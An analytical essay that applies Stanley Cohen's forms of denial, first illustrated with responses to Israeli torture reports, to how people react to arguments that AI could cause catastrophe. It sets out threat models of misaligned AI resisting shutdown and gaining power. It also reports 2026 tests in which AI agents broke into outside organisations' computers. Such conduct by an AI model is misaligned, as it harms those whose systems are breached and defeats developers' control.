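# Literal, interpretive and implicatory denial, and how people respond to AI catastrophe arguments

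## Cohen's three forms of denial

Literal, interpretive and implicatory denial are three ways people deflect disturbing information. In literal denial, a person says that the event did not happen. In interpretive denial, the person agrees that something happened but says that it was not what others call it. In implicatory denial, the person accepts both the event and its name but holds that nothing follows from it. The sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) drew these distinctions in *States of Denial* to explain how governments and ordinary citizens respond to news of torture, massacre and famine. They can also be used to sort responses to the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity.

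Cohen used "denial" for any statement or practice that keeps people from fully absorbing or acknowledging disturbing information. This is broader than the everyday use, in which saying that people are "in denial" means that they are wrong. When a government says there was no massacre, its officials may be telling the truth in good faith, lying, or in a half-aware state between the two, in which they know and do not know at once. Cohen admitted that the word strictly fits only people who in some sense know what they deny, a difficulty he called the denial paradox, but he never found a better word.

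### Where the question came from

Cohen (1942–2013) grew up in a comfortable Jewish family in Johannesburg under apartheid. He trained as a social worker, moved to England at 21 and made his name as a criminologist with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how newspapers, politicians and experts portray a group as a threat to society. His colleague Paul Rock, who tells this history in *Stanley Cohen* (2014), says that the official replies to torture reports, which Cohen studied later, have the opposite effect to a moral panic because they calm people down.

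The question behind *States of Denial* predated both lines of work. On a winter night in the mid-1950s, when Cohen was 12 or 13, he looked out of the window at the old Zulu man his family had hired as a night watchman, huddled over a charcoal fire. Then he got into an over-warm bed and wondered why the man was out there and he was inside. He came to believe that he knew something was deeply wrong, but also knew he could not live in permanent awareness of it. His awareness came and went, and was more often absent. Later he began to wonder why friends from the same schools and streets, who read the same newspapers, apparently did not see what he saw. His other guesses, which partly anticipated his later typology, were that perhaps they saw it and did not care, or saw nothing wrong in it.

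Cohen moved to Israel at the start of the 1980s and became involved in human rights work. In 1990 he and Daphna Golan, research director of the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem, began to study allegations that interrogators were torturing Palestinian detainees. Israelis' reactions to the evidence he and Golan published brought him back to a question he had thought about since his childhood in South Africa and asks throughout the book: what do people do with their knowledge of others' suffering, and how does that knowledge affect them?

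### What each form concedes and what it refuses

Literal denial is denial in the dictionary sense, the assertion that something did not happen, does not exist or is not true. Cohen's examples include a mother who insists that her husband could not have done that to their daughter, and a government that says there was no massacre. Literal denial also includes denying knowledge of the facts, as in "we didn't notice anything."

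In interpretive denial, the speaker accepts the facts but rejects the meaning that others see in them. A private example is "I am a social drinker, not an alcoholic", and a public one is an official describing a forced expulsion as a "transfer of populations". Both speakers accept what happened but dispute how it should be classified. Interpretive denial relies heavily on euphemism and technical jargon, though Cohen allowed that some people are genuinely unable to grasp what the facts mean to others.

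In implicatory denial, the speaker accepts the facts and their usual meaning but denies or minimises the psychological, political or moral implications that conventionally follow. A passenger on the underground sees a mugging and knows what it is, but denies any responsibility as a citizen to step in. A newspaper reader accepts that children are starving to death in Somalia but finds this neither disturbing nor a reason to do anything. Cohen coined the word "implicatory", which he called clumsy, because he wanted a single term for the many excuses, justifications and evasions people use to avoid acting on what they know.

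These excuses can be sound. Cohen wrote that it might be stupid to tackle a mugger, and that there may be nothing a person far away can do about death squads in Colombia. He viewed inaction differently when people know what can and should be done, have the means to do it and run no risk. Much ordinary inaction does not meet all of these conditions.

Cohen contrasted all three forms of denial with acknowledgement, though that term did not entirely satisfy him either. People who acknowledge a piece of information see a problem that needs their attention, feel anger or sympathy, and do something about it. For an ordinary citizen, this could be as modest as donating, signing a petition or joining an organisation. Acknowledgement is still a high standard because it requires an appropriate response in thought, feeling and conduct, and people who agree on every fact can disagree about what is appropriate.

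### One report and the replies to it

B'Tselem published Cohen and Golan's *The Interrogation of Palestinians During the Intifada* in March 1991, in the fourth year of the Palestinian uprising. Its central evidence was testimony from 41 men whom the security services had interrogated during the previous year. Nearly all described the same routine, which included sleep deprivation, hours with a sack over the head, long periods tied up in painful positions, and severe beatings. Interrogators had beaten all but one of them. The sample came from a list of 60 people who had already alleged ill-treatment, so the testimony could show a consistent pattern but not how common the methods were among detainees in general. Cohen and Golan checked the claims against medical reports and other outside evidence where possible.

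In 1987 an official commission under Justice Moshe Landau found that agents of the General Security Service (GSS), Israel's internal security agency, had lied to the courts for 16 years about using force to obtain confessions. The commission condemned the lying but approved the use of "moderate physical pressure", within limits it kept secret.

Cohen later summed up the reactions to the 1991 report as a sequence: outright denial (it doesn't happen), then attacks on the organisation as biased or gullible, then renaming (something happens, but it is not torture), then justification. A follow-up report, Cohen and Golan's *The Interrogation of Palestinians During the Intifada* (1992), names the people who reacted, so readers can check his summary.

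There was some literal denial, but less than the summary suggests. The army at first rejected the allegations, according to JTA's 1991 article *Three inquiries look at charges Israeli security abused Arabs*. The Ministry of Justice did not say whether they were true and complained that the report lacked the identifying details it needed to respond. Human Rights Watch observed that Israel had neither directly denied the practices nor explained how they were consistent with the ban on torture. The firmest literal denials came from people outside the government. The newspaper *Ha'aretz* interviewed eleven right-wing public figures, who tended to disbelieve the report, which apparently only three of them had read. Rabbi Shlomo Goren, a former chief rabbi, said the Jews who worked for the GSS were incapable of doing anything bad.

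The phrase "moderate physical pressure" expressed the interpretive denial. Landau argued in an open letter to a newspaper that the international prohibitions concern "severe" pain and suffering, and that his commission had ruled out any pressure reaching that level. The same form of denial appeared in the dispute over the death of a detainee, Mustafa Akawi, in February 1992, which was less about what the interrogators had done than about whether it was torture. According to Human Rights Watch, GSS interrogators freely admitted that they had left him handcuffed and hooded in a bitterly cold corridor for at least several hours and had beaten him at least once.

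Other Israelis accepted that the methods were real, or were willing to suppose so, but rejected the conclusion. Dan Margalit, a well-known liberal journalist, wrote about Palestinians in a passing car who had apparently harassed a group of girls, including his daughter. He said the GSS could use as much moderate physical pressure as Landau permitted to find the culprits, and that he did not care what B'Tselem would write about it. Limor Livnat, a member of the Likud party's central committee, placed the values of a Jewish state above those of democracy. These are implicatory denials because neither speaker needed to dispute the facts or what they were called.

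Cohen and Golan replied that Landau had three options, but the newspaper that had printed his letter refused to publish their reply. He could show that none of the methods were in use, which would be literal denial if he merely asserted it. He could say that the secret guidelines allowed them, but then "moderate" would have to have a quite extraordinary meaning. Or he could move from denial to acknowledgement by conceding that the methods went beyond the guidelines, in which case he ought to denounce them and support an independent inquiry.

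Individual speakers often used several forms of denial at once. According to the follow-up report, a number of commentators first questioned the credibility of B'Tselem and its informants, then argued that the methods were justified even if interrogators did use them. The second argument makes the first unnecessary, but the two work well together as a defence because a critic who proves that the methods were used must still show that they were unjustified.

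Cohen says that silence followed the arguments. Liberals began to say that abuses were built into the situation, that nothing could change before a political settlement, and that they did not want to hear about it all the time. Torture dropped out of the news because it was no longer newsworthy. His 2001 preface also calls the official and mainstream response venomous, but the record from 1992 is milder. Cohen and Golan judged the Israeli press coverage sympathetic and fair at the time, and the authorities announced three inquiries within two months. Major General Rafael Vardi, who led the army's inquiry, examined sixteen complaints and recommended further investigation of eight. The other two inquiries stayed inside the GSS or shared its secrecy, and the authorities did not meet B'Tselem's demand for an independent body. The silence therefore followed a real but partial response. Cohen and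 Golan suspected that the secret committee had done harm by making the government appear to have responded.

### Where discrediting the source fits

Cohen's typology has no separate form for attacks on the messenger. In his chapter on perpetrators and officials, which a Serbian journal printed in translation as Koen's *Stanje poricanja* (2003), he writes that literal denial usually includes criticism of the observer's reliability and objectivity, such as claims that victims lie for political gain or that human rights workers are prejudiced or naive. Later in the chapter he lists the same tactic under "counter-attack", which governments use when a charge looks undeniable and they want to talk about who is making it instead.

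Lisa White (2010), in *Discourse, Denial and Dehumanisation*, encountered the same ambiguity when she interviewed ten men who said that state forces had abused them in detention in Northern Ireland. Officials had dismissed such testimony as propaganda. White places the "propaganda" label between the forms, then treats it as literal denial because officials used it to tell the public that the story was false. She classes officials' attack on a police doctor who had publicised evidence of injuries as implicatory denial.

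An attack on a source is literal denial if it is meant to show that the source is unreliable and the events therefore probably did not occur. It is closer to implicatory denial if it is meant to show that the critic has no right to be heard, whatever the facts. Landau's letter contains both. He called B'Tselem's method of cross-checking testimony worthless, which bears on the facts, and said that publication had helped Israel's enemies, which does not. Criticizing a source's reliability can be entirely proper. Cohen and Golan granted that detainees may exaggerate, and they had set aside some testimony as too incomplete or unreliable to use.

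### Who denies, and what goes missing

Cohen also distinguished forms of denial by who does the denying. Personal denial happens in one person's mind, as when a patient forgets a diagnosis of terminal cancer. Official denial is public, organised and backed by the resources of a state. Cultural denial lies between them. A society reaches an unwritten agreement about what people may publicly remember or admit, without orders from above or fear of punishment. On a smaller scale, families, police forces and government departments learn to keep quiet about whatever would threaten the group's picture of itself, and different levels of an organisation can deliberately avoid knowing what the others are doing.

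Official and cultural denial reinforce each other. Claire Moon and Javier Treviño-Rangel's *Involved in something (involucrado en algo)* (2020) examines this in Mexico, where about 240,000 people had died in the government's "war on drugs" by 2020. Of the 68 people who took part in interviews and focus groups, 62 knew, directly or indirectly, at least one victim of killing, kidnapping, disappearance or illegal detention. Their main explanation was that the victims must have been "involved in something", which was also the government's line, although interviews of this kind cannot establish who learned the phrase from whom. Moon and Treviño-Rangel add that looking away can help people keep functioning when they are themselves at risk and have few options, a point that Cohen's own work underplays.

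The linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky admired the political parts of the book but objected to all the psychology. In *The other side of the street*, Cohen told his friend Laurie Taylor that Chomsky had asked whether it matters to a Vietnamese peasant under a falling bomb that the man who ordered it is denying the nature of his act. The objection has force for judging official denial, most of which Cohen himself thought was calculated and seldom called for subtle psychology. It has less force for bystanders, because human rights organisations work on the belief that people would act if they knew, and Cohen had seen people who knew but still did not act.

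Cohen's last division is by what a person's response lacks, which may be cognition (acknowledging the facts), emotion (being disturbed by them), morality (recognising wrongness or responsibility) or action (taking steps). A response can lack some of these and not others, as in the case of General Shlomo Gazit, a former head of Israeli military intelligence. Gazit did not dispute B'Tselem's claims. He called the acts horrific and said he was not proud of them. Yet he supported Landau's instructions "in sorrow", because he thought the underlying problem was Israeli rule over a large Arab population and that ugly conduct would continue as long as that rule did. He acknowledged the facts, was disturbed by them and shared much of the moral judgement, but he rejected the remedy that B'Tselem proposed. On Cohen's scheme this counts as implicatory denial, and it is also a political argument that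 could be right.

### What an AI catastrophe argument says

An AI catastrophe argument is an argument that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower most or all of humanity. The most familiar version starts with companies' attempts to build systems that match and then surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, including designing better AI. Developers train such a system by adjusting it until it behaves well in tests, rather than writing out its aims line by line, and good behaviour in tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. The system may therefore be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend and would reject. People can correct a weak system or switch it off, but a system that plans better than its overseers might prevent them from doing so, since staying in operation and gaining money, computing power or influence would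 help with almost any aim. If people came to depend on many such systems, they could lose control permanently.

Some versions of the argument do not require misalignment. A small group could use an obedient system to design a pandemic virus or seize a state, or companies and governments could hand over one decision after another until people could no longer take them back. People who make these arguments disagree about how likely catastrophe is and how soon it might come, but most want action, such as more safety research, tests before release, legal limits or a halt to development. A major difference from the cases Cohen studied is that an AI catastrophe has not happened and may never happen. The men B'Tselem interviewed could describe what interrogators had done to them, but the evidence about AI comes from how present systems behave and from reasoning about what later ones would do.

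## When a response counts as denial at all

Even a true statement can count as denial under Cohen's broad definition. People who accuse someone of being "in denial" usually mean that the person knows, at some level, that the information is right, which is a narrower claim and harder to prove.

### The denial paradox

Suppose a woman says "I didn't know" about something her husband did. Calling this denial assumes that she did know, since otherwise she is only reporting her ignorance. This is Cohen's denial paradox. The assumption holds for only some of the statements he called denials.

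A response is not denial when it is true and made in good faith, and the two sides can then exchange evidence in the ordinary way. It is denial when the speaker is lying. Cohen considered deliberately avoiding information to be close to lying, although it deceives nobody. An example is taking a different route to avoid seeing homeless beggars.

Cohen was most interested in the state between knowing and not knowing, in which a person does both at once. He suggested it might describe the villagers around Mauthausen, a Nazi concentration camp in Austria, whom the historian Gordon Horwitz interviewed forty years later. Many said they had seen the smoke and heard the rumours but had not really known what was going on, and they had not asked many questions. Psychoanalysts explain such states as an unconscious defence against unbearable thoughts, and cognitive psychologists as a filter on what the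 mind takes in. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre ridiculed the idea of an unconscious mechanism and wrote of "bad faith", in which the mind knowingly deceives itself. Cohen conceded that outsiders have no access to these mental processes, whichever theory is right.

His three forms of denial classify what a person denies, but they do not show whether the denial is honest, calculated or something in between. "AI systems cannot plan an attack on their own" is a literal denial whether the speaker is an engineer who has tested the systems and found that they fail, a lobbyist who has read test results showing that they succeed, or someone who stopped following the news about AI because it frightened him.

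The paradox also makes some forms of denial harder to establish than others. In literal denial, the speaker claims not to know, so the accuser has to show that he does. In interpretive denial, an official who calls an expulsion a "transfer" plainly knows that people were moved, and the open question is whether he also knows that the word misleads. In implicatory denial, the speaker accepts the facts and their meaning. Cohen wrote that the issue there is doing the right thing with knowledge, not whether the speaker has it. The accuser therefore has to show that the implication follows, which takes a moral or political argument and no theory of the speaker's mind.

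### What there is to know about an AI catastrophe

Because an AI catastrophe is a forecast, "knowing about it" could mean several things.

It could mean knowing that the catastrophe will occur. Nobody knows this, including the most alarmed people. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI developer Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone who predicts that humanity will get through the decade could accept a figure only a little above 10 per cent and still expect to be right, so that prediction cannot count as denial of a known fact.

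It could also mean knowing that there is a serious risk. People can deny a risk as well as an event. A smoker who has read the medical evidence and says that cigarettes are harmless is denying something true, even if he lives to 95. How large a risk must be to count as serious depends on what is at stake. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA managers said that they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 Space Shuttle launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit for a technology that might threaten the species. By this standard, a sceptic who is 99 per cent sure that AI will not cause a catastrophe still concedes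 a 1 per cent risk, which is 100,000 times too high.

Finally, it could mean knowing that informed people say the risk is serious. Their warnings are public, and anyone who claims that no serious researcher is worried could learn otherwise in a few minutes of reading. But a person can know about the warnings and still reject them, because other researchers do, and Price himself grants that there are major figures on both sides.

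An accuser who says that someone denies the danger, in the strict sense, has to show that the person knows to some degree that a serious risk exists. The accuser does not have to show that the person knows the outcome, because then nobody could ever deny a forecast. Showing that the person knows about the warnings is not enough, because people can hear them and honestly disagree. But the warnings do give people a reason to look into the risk, so someone who hears them and deliberately avoids examining them is somewhat like the pedestrian who avoids the beggars. Many people, though, never examine the warnings because they are busy.

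### The dispute over "AI deniers"

There is a good case for using the word "denial". Some of the people issuing the warnings are building the systems, and they give odds that no passenger would accept from an airline. During tests in 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside organisations' computers, so systems acting beyond their developers' control are no longer only hypothetical. Futrelle cites both the odds and the break-ins against those he calls "risk deniers". If Price is right about the low bar, anyone who dismisses this evidence without an argument is keeping disturbing information at a distance, which is what Cohen meant by denial.

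Bregman (2026), a former sceptic, describes doing something like this in *Yes, you should panic about AI*. He recalls agreeing for years with critics who called AI a con. When he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI, he thought it a waste of talent. He now thinks the people he listened to sounded reasonable but were repeatedly wrong, while the people who sounded insane were repeatedly right. His story makes it plausible that some people reject the warnings because of how they sound, but it is weaker as an argument about catastrophe. The sceptics he has in mind thought AI was a hoax or a bubble and would not improve, and being wrong about that does not make someone wrong about whether powerful AI can be controlled. The forecasters who predicted the progress deserve a hearing on the danger, but it is too early to check their forecasts of catastrophe.

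The main objection to the word "denial" is that it assumes what its user ought to prove. Richard Stevens, a lawyer, made this objection in January 2026 in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. He was replying to Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company, who had written that society was entering the first stage of grief because people feared losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. Stevens noticed that the argument shifted between "denialism", which means rejecting established facts despite strong evidence, and "denial", which is a psychological response to discomfort. An accuser who shifts between them can diagnose his opponents without having established any facts. Stevens called this poisoning the well, because it turns an audience against the critics before it has heard them.

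Rosenberg complained about people who doubted AI's progress, much of which anyone can check by using the products. Predictions of catastrophe can't be checked that way, so Stevens's objection has more force there than in the case he wrote about. Treating disagreement as a symptom also makes the charge of denial impossible to refute, since even a calm and thorough reply can be attributed to an especially good defence mechanism. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines the catastrophe argument link by link, from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to superintelligence and then lethal misalignment. Readers who think El Louadi is wrong can say which link he gets wrong, and calling him a denier would not help them do that.

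The label also covers opinions that have little to do with one another. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, lists three kinds of denialism: saying that AI is incompetent, that it merely matches patterns, and that its economic effects will be small. None of these is a view about catastrophe, and someone could reject all three and still think AI safe. At the end, Mounk admits that he is convinced AI's importance is, if anything, underhyped, yet finds it hard to act on that knowledge. This fits Cohen's strict sense better than most of what he reports about his opponents, because he says himself that he has the knowledge. He also gives ordinary reasons for not acting, such as not being a programmer and not knowing the right people to talk to, and these may be sufficient.

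Defenders of the word "denial" can reply that it need not assume any conclusion about the future, because it can apply to the risk rather than the outcome, and to how a person handles evidence rather than the opinion they reach. Price criticised the journal *Nature* in this way for a 2023 editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He said the editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be as certain as such a dismissal required.

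Price did not call the editors deniers. He wrote that the most charitable explanation was that they had missed the low-bar principle altogether, which would be a mistake about risk rather than a sign of hidden knowledge. I think this is the sceptics' best reply.

Setting a low bar of evidence for taking a warning seriously can show that someone was reckless to dismiss it, but reckless people are often sincere. The bar must still be above zero, because otherwise we would have to take any story seriously if it were frightening enough.

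Sceptics also have a reason for discounting the developers' odds. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks, whereas cigarette makers in the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise describes the destruction of humanity as a story that the industry has imposed. If they are right, the warnings are weaker evidence than they appear, and it is reasonable to discount them because the companies have an interest in making them. Believers can answer that some of the evidence came from people who had little to gain. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic when he gave his warning in September 2026, and outsiders were the first to expose some of the break-ins by OpenAI's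 agents. Price advises ignoring attacks on a messenger's motives unless they bear on the credibility of the message, and the same rule should apply to attacks on sceptics' motives.

### Panic as the opposite error

Sceptics can offer a diagnosis in return, moral panic, which also comes from Cohen. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), he applied the term to the alarm over the Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups of the 1960s. Later writers drew five elements from his account: concern about a threat, hostility towards the people blamed for it, wide agreement that something must be done, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and volatility, meaning that the alarm erupts and fades suddenly. In an introduction written thirty years later, Cohen stressed that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated its extent or importance, not that it is unreal.

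In the same introduction, Cohen connected moral panic with his three forms of denial. He thought sociologists should expose under-reaction as well as over-reaction, and he wanted to encourage "something like moral panics" about mass atrocities. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, places moral panic and denial at opposite ends of one scale and points out that sociologists had no category between them for a morally appropriate reaction. Yet anyone who calls a reaction excessive or inadequate must have some idea of an appropriate one.

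Sometimes there is a clear standard for judging whether a response is proportionate. Cohen imagined a country where about 200 asylum seekers a year made false claims, and said that talk of a "flood" of bogus applicants would surely be out of proportion. Brisman and South (2015), in *New “Folk Devils,” Denials and Climate Change*, applied his ideas of denial and moral panic to organised climate contrarianism, where reactions can be measured against a large body of settled science. AI catastrophe has no such count or settled science, so people who say "you are in denial" or "you are panicking" are relying on rival estimates of the same uncertain risk, and are also making a claim about the other person's state of mind.

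Critics who call alarm about AI a panic differ in how much they claim. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* applies the word "technopanic" to alarm that relies on fear appeals and inflated threats, but concedes that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics of AI have argued levelheadedly. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called AI anxiety rational but the previous ten days of conversation about it "absurd and irresponsible". Both object to the way people talk and leave open how large the danger is. Borella (2026) saw "the hallmarks of a moral panic" in warnings about jobs, misinformation and energy use rather than extinction. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, went further and wrote of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism". This diagnosis has the same fault as Rosenberg's diagnosis of grief, which was aimed at the other side.

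The reaction to AI warnings fits Cohen's concept of moral panic only in part. Its sudden growth looks like a panic. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, whereas a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. The argument had hardly changed, but the break-ins had happened between the two posts, and people may reasonably pay more attention to an old argument when there is new evidence for it. There is no wide agreement, as the dispute over the label shows. Cohen also thought that a successful panic needs a soft target with little power, which hardly describes the largest AI companies, who are being blamed here. Garland separates moral panics, which concern threats to a group's moral code, from fear of material hazards such as nuclear disaster. Most AI catastrophe arguments are about a material hazard, although accusations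 that companies are gambling with people's lives add moral blame.

Some sociologists have tried to make "moral panic" a neutral term. David, Rohloff and colleagues note in *The Idea of Moral Panic* that researchers may hesitate to apply it to climate change because they think people are reacting too little. Rohloff (2013), in *Moral panics as civilising and decivilising processes?*, uses a definition that does not presuppose over-reaction. Under her definition, a moral panic about AI could be fully warranted, so calling concern about AI a moral panic would not refute it. Cohen's broad use of "denial" similarly allows a denial to be true. In everyday argument both terms still imply an accusation, so a speaker who means them neutrally should say so.

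### Conditions for using either label fairly

Garland observes that "moral panic" is almost always an outsider's description, which the people described would reject. The same is true of "denial". In Garland's account, Philip Jenkins handled such a label well by treating it as a hypothesis that could fail. Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics, set out to show that alarm about child pornography on the internet was another example. His investigation convinced him that the problem was real and neglected, and he said so in print.

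Anyone who wants to call a sceptic a denier, or a believer a panicker, should be able to do the following:

1. State the exact claim at issue. Doubting that AI will kill everyone by 2036 is different from doubting that it ever could, and neither is the same as doubting that it will change the economy.
2. Answer the person's reasons before explaining their psychology. El Louadi's objections are owed this, and so is Hubinger's estimate.
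3. Offer evidence about the person's state of mind beyond the fact that they disagree. For a sceptic, this could be private remarks that contradict public ones, or a habit of refusing to look at test results. For a believer, it could be alarm far beyond what their own stated odds would justify, or a refusal to look at reassuring results.
4. Describe what a proportionate response would be, so that others can dispute the standard as well as the verdict.
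5. Say what evidence would lead them to withdraw the label.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, especially when the critic knows the other person only from an article or a post. A critic who cannot meet it can still argue that the other person is wrong or has been careless with a serious risk.

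## Sorting a response to an AI warning step by step

Anyone can work out which part of a warning a response rejects without guessing at the speaker's motives. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the warning exactly: what could happen, how likely it is and by when.
2. Split it into facts, meaning and implications.
3. Find the first part that the response rejects.
4. Check whether the speaker gives a reason for rejecting it.
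5. Code the statement, not the person.

The order matters in the third step because someone who sees no danger has no reason to act against it, so their inaction follows from literal denial and needs no second label. The fourth step never changes the form of denial, but it shows whether there is an argument to answer, since a statement coded as literal denial may still be true.

### What Coxon and Hubinger said

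Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He explained why in seven posts on X, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes that sentence, which became the best-known part of the thread. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he also expected that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

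Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent in a reply in which he said Coxon was correct. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. He thought the risk from existing models was low and was worried about rapid advances and self-improving systems, a qualification that PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes but many retellings left out.

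Coxon described what developers believe, gave no number and covered the period to about 2030. Hubinger estimated the danger itself, putting the chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036 at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, included outcomes other than extinction when he wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". A reply can contradict one of these claims without contradicting the others. Hubinger's is the easiest to work with because it is the most exact.

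### Facts, meaning and implications

The factual part of this warning covers past events and a prediction. The past events include the 2026 break-ins, which Marks cited as evidence that nobody can yet reliably align these systems. The prediction is that later systems will be able to kill everyone and may do so. A reply that rejects either part is a literal denial.

People can accept the record and still disagree about what it means, such as whether the break-ins were early signs of losing control or ordinary security failures. They can also disagree about what Hubinger's number means. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observes that inside an AI company, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear it as a safety alarm. "Ten per cent is just what researchers say when they have no idea" is therefore an interpretive denial.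 It is less comforting than it sounds, because someone who has no idea whether a technology is lethal cannot call it safe.

The implications are harder to identify. Hubinger's post did not propose a remedy. Coxon urged researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions, and he wrote in his sixth post that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Rejecting one remedy is a narrower position than rejecting any need to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but his own proposal for pacing AI development ruled out a halt to training. His position on the ban is an implicatory denial in Cohen's sense. Coding it this way does not settle whether pacing would be enough, which is a policy question.

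### Two premises and four ways to survive

People reject the forecast for very different reasons, so it needs splitting further. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) divides the argument into two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two main ways.

The first premise fails if the science proves too hard, which the three philosophers call a technical plateau. They doubt this will save anyone, partly because millions of human-level AI systems could be dangerous even if none is superintelligent. The premise also fails if humanity bans the research, which they call a cultural plateau. A ban is hard to achieve because every government and company has an incentive to carry on while the others stop.

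The second premise fails if powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity. Indifference to people would be enough, though such systems might still compete with people for resources. The premise also fails if people can reliably detect and disable any dangerous system, but this oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

Only "it can't be built" and "it would be harmless anyway" are plain denials of the danger. Someone who says "governments will ban it before it gets that far" also expects humanity to survive, but only because people will take the warning seriously. This response is close to acknowledgement if the speaker supports a ban, but closer to implicatory denial if they are using other people's future action as an excuse to do nothing. The same goes for "the engineers will keep it under control". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne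 point out that a technical plateau would require very little of us, while the other routes to survival require work, such as turning accidents into support for a ban or paying for better ways to detect misaligned systems.

They also use the four routes to estimate the risk. Humanity is destroyed only if every route fails, so they multiply the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier routes have failed. Someone who gives each route a 50 per cent chance of working gets a 6.25 per cent chance of destruction (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). At 90 per cent for each route, the chance of destruction is 0.01 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is about 66 per cent.

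These sums do not test Hubinger's figure directly. The paper covers a few thousand years and counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, whereas Hubinger spoke of everyone dying within ten years. Over a decade, humanity could also survive because dangerous systems arrive later. The answer also depends on how many routes the estimator lists. A fifth route with a 50 per cent chance of working would cut the result from 6.25 per cent to about 3.1 per cent. The method is most useful for finding out where two people disagree.

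### Three easier replies

These replies are invented, but people have published versions of all of them.

Someone who responds "They're chatbots. They'll never take over anything" rejects the first premise without giving a reason. This is a literal denial, specifically a capability denial. Nathan Lambert gives reasons for a more careful view in his newsletter Interconnects. He expects AI to speed up AI research by less than many insiders think, because models that are superhuman at mathematics and software remain weak at intuition and creativity, and because human organisations still slow the work down. His denial has the same form, but someone who believes the warning can examine his reasons and answer them.

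Someone who says "The break-ins were badly run tests. It's a security problem like any other" is making an interpretive denial, because they accept that the events happened but dispute what kind of events they were. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, made a careful version of this argument to the journalist Peter Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. He said the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and thought better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and readily admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Someone could therefore agree with him about the break-ins and still agree with Hubinger about the next decade.

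One response is "They're just talking up the share price." Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as the companies prepared to sell shares to the public. This is a literal denial of Coxon's claim that developers sincerely believe in the danger. In his case there is some evidence against a marketing motive, since he told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested and no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. That does not settle the matter for Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic. But even proof of a marketing motive would not show that the risk is low.

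### What 10 per cent over a decade amounts to

The harder replies depend on what a probability commits a person to. Suppose the risk were exactly 10 per cent over ten years and the same in every year. If *p* is the risk in one year, the chance of surviving all ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which has to equal 0.9. Then *p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 per cent a year, roughly 1 in 95. Hubinger thinks existing models pose little of the risk, so he would presumably put the early years below this average and the later ones above it.

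Cars kill over a million of the world's eight billion people each year, or roughly 1 in 8,000, so the AI risk would be about 80 times as high. It would also be roughly comparable to the risk from all other causes of death combined. If people faced only a constant 1.05 per cent risk of death each year, they would live for about 95 years on average. The AI risk would be far higher than a healthy twenty-year-old's ordinary risk of dying in a given year, but much lower than a ninety-year-old's. The comparison leaves out the large difference that ordinary deaths leave other people alive.

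None of this shows what a particular person should do, because that depends on how much their action would change the odds. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say in a footnote that when choosing a safety strategy, the chance of doom given that strategy may matter more than the overall chance.

Two people can both accept the 10 per cent figure and be consistent, even though one has an overwhelming reason to act and the other has almost none. Suppose one runs an AI company and could lower the risk to 9 per cent by delaying a system. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, lives on average. The other works in a shop and is considering writing to a legislator. If the letter would lower the risk by one part in a trillion, it would save 0.008 of a life on average, and an evening spent helping a neighbour might do more good.

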